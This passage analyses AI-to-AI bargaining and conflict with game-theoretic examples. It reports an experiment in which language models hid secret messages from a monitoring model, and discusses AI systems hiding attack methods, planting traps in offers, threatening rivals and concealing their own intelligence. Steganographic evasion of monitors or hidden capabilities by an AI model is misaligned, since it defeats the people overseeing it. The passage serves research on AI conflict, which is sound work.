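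Hiding strength may hold up better than bluffing as AI systems improve. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, Motwani and colleagues had one language model conceal a message in ordinary text for a second model to decode, while an equally capable model watched for hidden messages. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 got its message through undetected 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 26 per cent. These are old models, and passing a secret to a partner is different from hiding strength from a rival. But the result is evidence against the assumption that detection beats concealment when both improve together.

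B can also avoid leaving clues. If it uses isolated machines to test a new method of attack and never mentions the method, A may have nothing to reason from, however intelligent A is.

### What better reasoning leaves unchanged

The rivals in Fearon's and Fey and Ramsay's models already reason perfectly, so improving the reasoning of real systems would make them more like these rivals. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability. They also expect that as AI systems become more capable, the wish to keep secrets will limit what the systems tell each other more than any difficulty in communicating.

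Exact calculation can even make war more likely. In the one-offer example, if the probability that B is strong is 0.59, the low offer is worth 0.405 to A on average and the safe offer is worth 0.4. A human negotiator might not notice such a small difference, or might choose the safe offer out of caution. A system that calculated exactly and cared only about its own payoff would make the low offer, accepting a 59 per cent chance of war and an average combined loss of 0.118 to the two sides for a gain of 0.005 to itself.

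Some good reasoners might refuse the gamble if their rival were very similar to them. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning that treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar opponent will choose. Suppose that two copies of the same model have two disputes like the one-offer example, and each makes the offer in one. They decide how to bargain before either learns whether it is strong. If both gamble, each expects 0.45 from the offer it makes and 0.45 from the offer it receives, or 0.9 in all. If both play safe, each gets 0.4 and 0.6, or 1 in all. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice should therefore play safe.

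This reasoning is fragile. A copy that already knew it was strong would get 0.6 from the other's offer either way, so it would gain by gambling. Separately trained systems would also have less reason to think their choices were linked.

Better reasoning also does not make a system's goals more peaceful. Clifton points out that some goals shrink the range of outcomes that a system prefers to fighting. One example is spite, or valuing a rival's losses for their own sake. Training could produce spite by rewarding systems for outscoring their opponents, because a system can then gain by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's.

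Suppose A and B each value the other's losses half as much as their own gains, and war still costs each of them 0.1. Each would then refuse any share more than about 0.03 below its chance of winning, whereas it would accept a share up to 0.1 below if it cared only about its own gains and losses. In the one-offer example, A would gamble whenever the probability that B is strong was below 0.82, rather than below 0.6.

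### Whether proof would arrive in time

The argument that superhuman reasoning removes the problem is strongest if AI systems can give each other reliable proof and make binding agreements. Clifton suggests that advanced systems could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty, but he gives three reasons why they might still fight.

One is competition early in the development of advanced AI. Opaque systems might be able to design more transparent successors, but the work could be slow, and a system that did it could fall behind. Suppose A and B each expect 0.45 of the prize if both stay opaque, which is half the prize minus an average loss of 0.05 from the risk of war. If both build transparent successors, each gets 0.5. If only one does, it falls behind and expects 0.35, while its rival expects 0.55. Each system does better by not building one, whatever its rival does, so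 both stay opaque and the risk of war remains.

Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could redesign themselves, inspect a rival's inner workings or foresee how a dispute would develop. They would then be not much better than humans at overcoming private information.

The last reason is that proof may have basic computational limits, which would apply even to very advanced systems. A complex system's willingness to fight is hard to summarise, and a rival might never be sure that it had seen everything.

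The argument about the order of abilities seems the strongest of the three. A system needs to find only one weakness to attack a rival, but to prove it will keep a promise, it must show something about everything it might do. Hammond and colleagues add that this kind of conflict could become cheaper and more common if AI systems get better at cyberattacks without getting equally better at defence. Cheaper war also makes the gamble in the one-offer example more attractive. The argument about computational limits is more speculative, since rivals need to prove only enough about themselves to find a deal.

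Conflict might not fall steadily as AI systems get better at proving their claims and making commitments, either. Clifton warns that slightly more credible commitments could increase the losses from threats, and unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives this some support.

For example, suppose A threatens to do 0.3 of damage to B unless B makes a concession worth 0.2 to A, and A would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. Half of all Bs would lose 0.2 by conceding. The other half care more about what A is demanding and would lose 0.4, and A can't tell which kind it faces. If A can bind itself with a device that carries out the threat half the time, B loses only 0.15 on average by refusing. Neither kind concedes, so A has no reason to make the threat. If the device works 80 per cent of the time, B loses 0.24 on average by refusing. The first group now concedes,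 and the threat is worth 0.06 to A on average. But the second group still refuses, so A carries out its threat in 40 per cent of all cases.

If the second group could prove that it would refuse, A would not threaten it. The danger arises when systems get better at committing to a course of action but not equally better at proving to others that they have done so.

### Clashing demands when nothing is hidden

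Rivals with no private information can still fight if both commit to incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) studies this problem with two AI systems that can commit to bargaining programs before they negotiate.

The model leaves out private information, although its author expects real AI systems to have some. The stated reason is that it would probably not change much about the most promising remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements, which leave both sides at least as well off however the bargaining goes. Clifton describes a related proposal called a surrogate goal. Developers would train an AI to treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, like a threat against what the developers care about. If someone then carried out the harmless threat, nobody would suffer.

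The one-offer example gives this claim some support. Suppose A and B arrange for any fight between them to cost each side 0.01 instead of 0.1. If they bargain with the lower cost in mind, A risks the low offer in more cases. For example, when A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is strong, it switches from the safe offer to the low one, and they fight 80 per cent of the time. If they bargain as though war still cost 0.1, which is what a surrogate goal is meant to achieve, they fight exactly as often as before and lose a tenth as much each time. This remedy works whether or not strength is hidden. But it makes fights less harmful without making them rarer, so it doesn't show that hidden strength stops being a cause of war.

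In the same model, capable rivals could create uncertainty on purpose. Alice might make herself unable to learn what Bob has committed to. If Bob knows that his commitment can't influence her, he gains less by rushing to commit to a high demand. But Bob may do the same, and each then has to choose a program without knowing the other's.

### Proof that invites an attack

In the earlier examples of unravelling, free proof of strength prevented war. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which it does the reverse. A defender is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an attacker that doesn't know which can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. The payoffs are:

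| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | defender gets 0, attacker gets −2 | defender gets −10, attacker gets 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | defender gets 2, attacker gets 1 | defender gets 2, attacker gets 2 |
| Stays away | defender gets 3, attacker gets 2 | defender gets 3, attacker gets 0 |

Without further information, the attacker does best with a minor attack, which is worth 1.5 to it on average and leaves the defender with 2. Suppose an AI on the defender's side knows whether the defender is strong and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, or −3.5 on average. The AI shares the defender's aims and makes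 no mistakes, yet the defender would be better off without it, or with an AI that had committed in advance to saying nothing.

The result depends on the two sides being unable to make a deal. If the payoffs were sums of money, a major attack would cost a weak defender 13 and bring the attacker only 3, compared with no attack. Both would be better off if the defender paid the attacker any amount between 3 and 13 not to attack, as long as the attacker kept its word. Rivals that can prove their strength but cannot hold each other to a settlement may therefore be worse off than rivals that can do neither.

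### When one rival reasons much better

The cases so far mostly concern rivals that improve together, but one may pull ahead. If A is the better reasoner, it will probably guess B's type more accurately, which usually makes its offers safer. But A's skill at planning a war is also a form of strength, and B may not be able to see it. Suppose B thinks the odds are even, while A knows that its planning gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the stake, B demands at least 0.4 of it and A at least 0.7, so they can't agree.

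A might struggle to correct B's estimate. If A's proof of its own strength is too complicated for B to follow, B has no more reason to believe it than an unsupported claim. Some proofs are much easier to check than to find, so this would not always be a problem. A could also demonstrate its skill, for example by writing down what B will do next and revealing the prediction afterwards. But B might respond by making its behaviour less predictable, which would remove part of A's advantage.

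B also has reason to distrust A's offers. Hammond and colleagues note that differences in size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another. Suppose that A and B have even odds of winning a war that would cost each of them 0.1, so each expects 0.4 from fighting, and A offers B 0.45. If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the offer contains a trap that would leave it with nothing, the offer is worth only 0.36, and B prefers to fight. A would have to offer at least 0.5. Since A would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid war, peace is still possible, but distrust has halved the bargaining range. Simple deals that B can check for itself would be safer for both.

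Being known as the better-informed side can also be a disadvantage. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, a defender does not know which of two situations it is in, and it does not guess because a wrong guess would be disastrous. The attacker chooses the action that works best against a passive defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender which situation it is in, the attacker expects a correct guess and changes its action, and the defender gets only 2. A system in this position would do better if its rival underestimated how much it knew, so it would also have a reason to hide its intelligence.

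These problems probably matter most when the gap between A and B is moderate, since a vastly stronger A would have little reason to bargain. If the gap were small, B could check most of A's claims and would have less reason to fear a trap.
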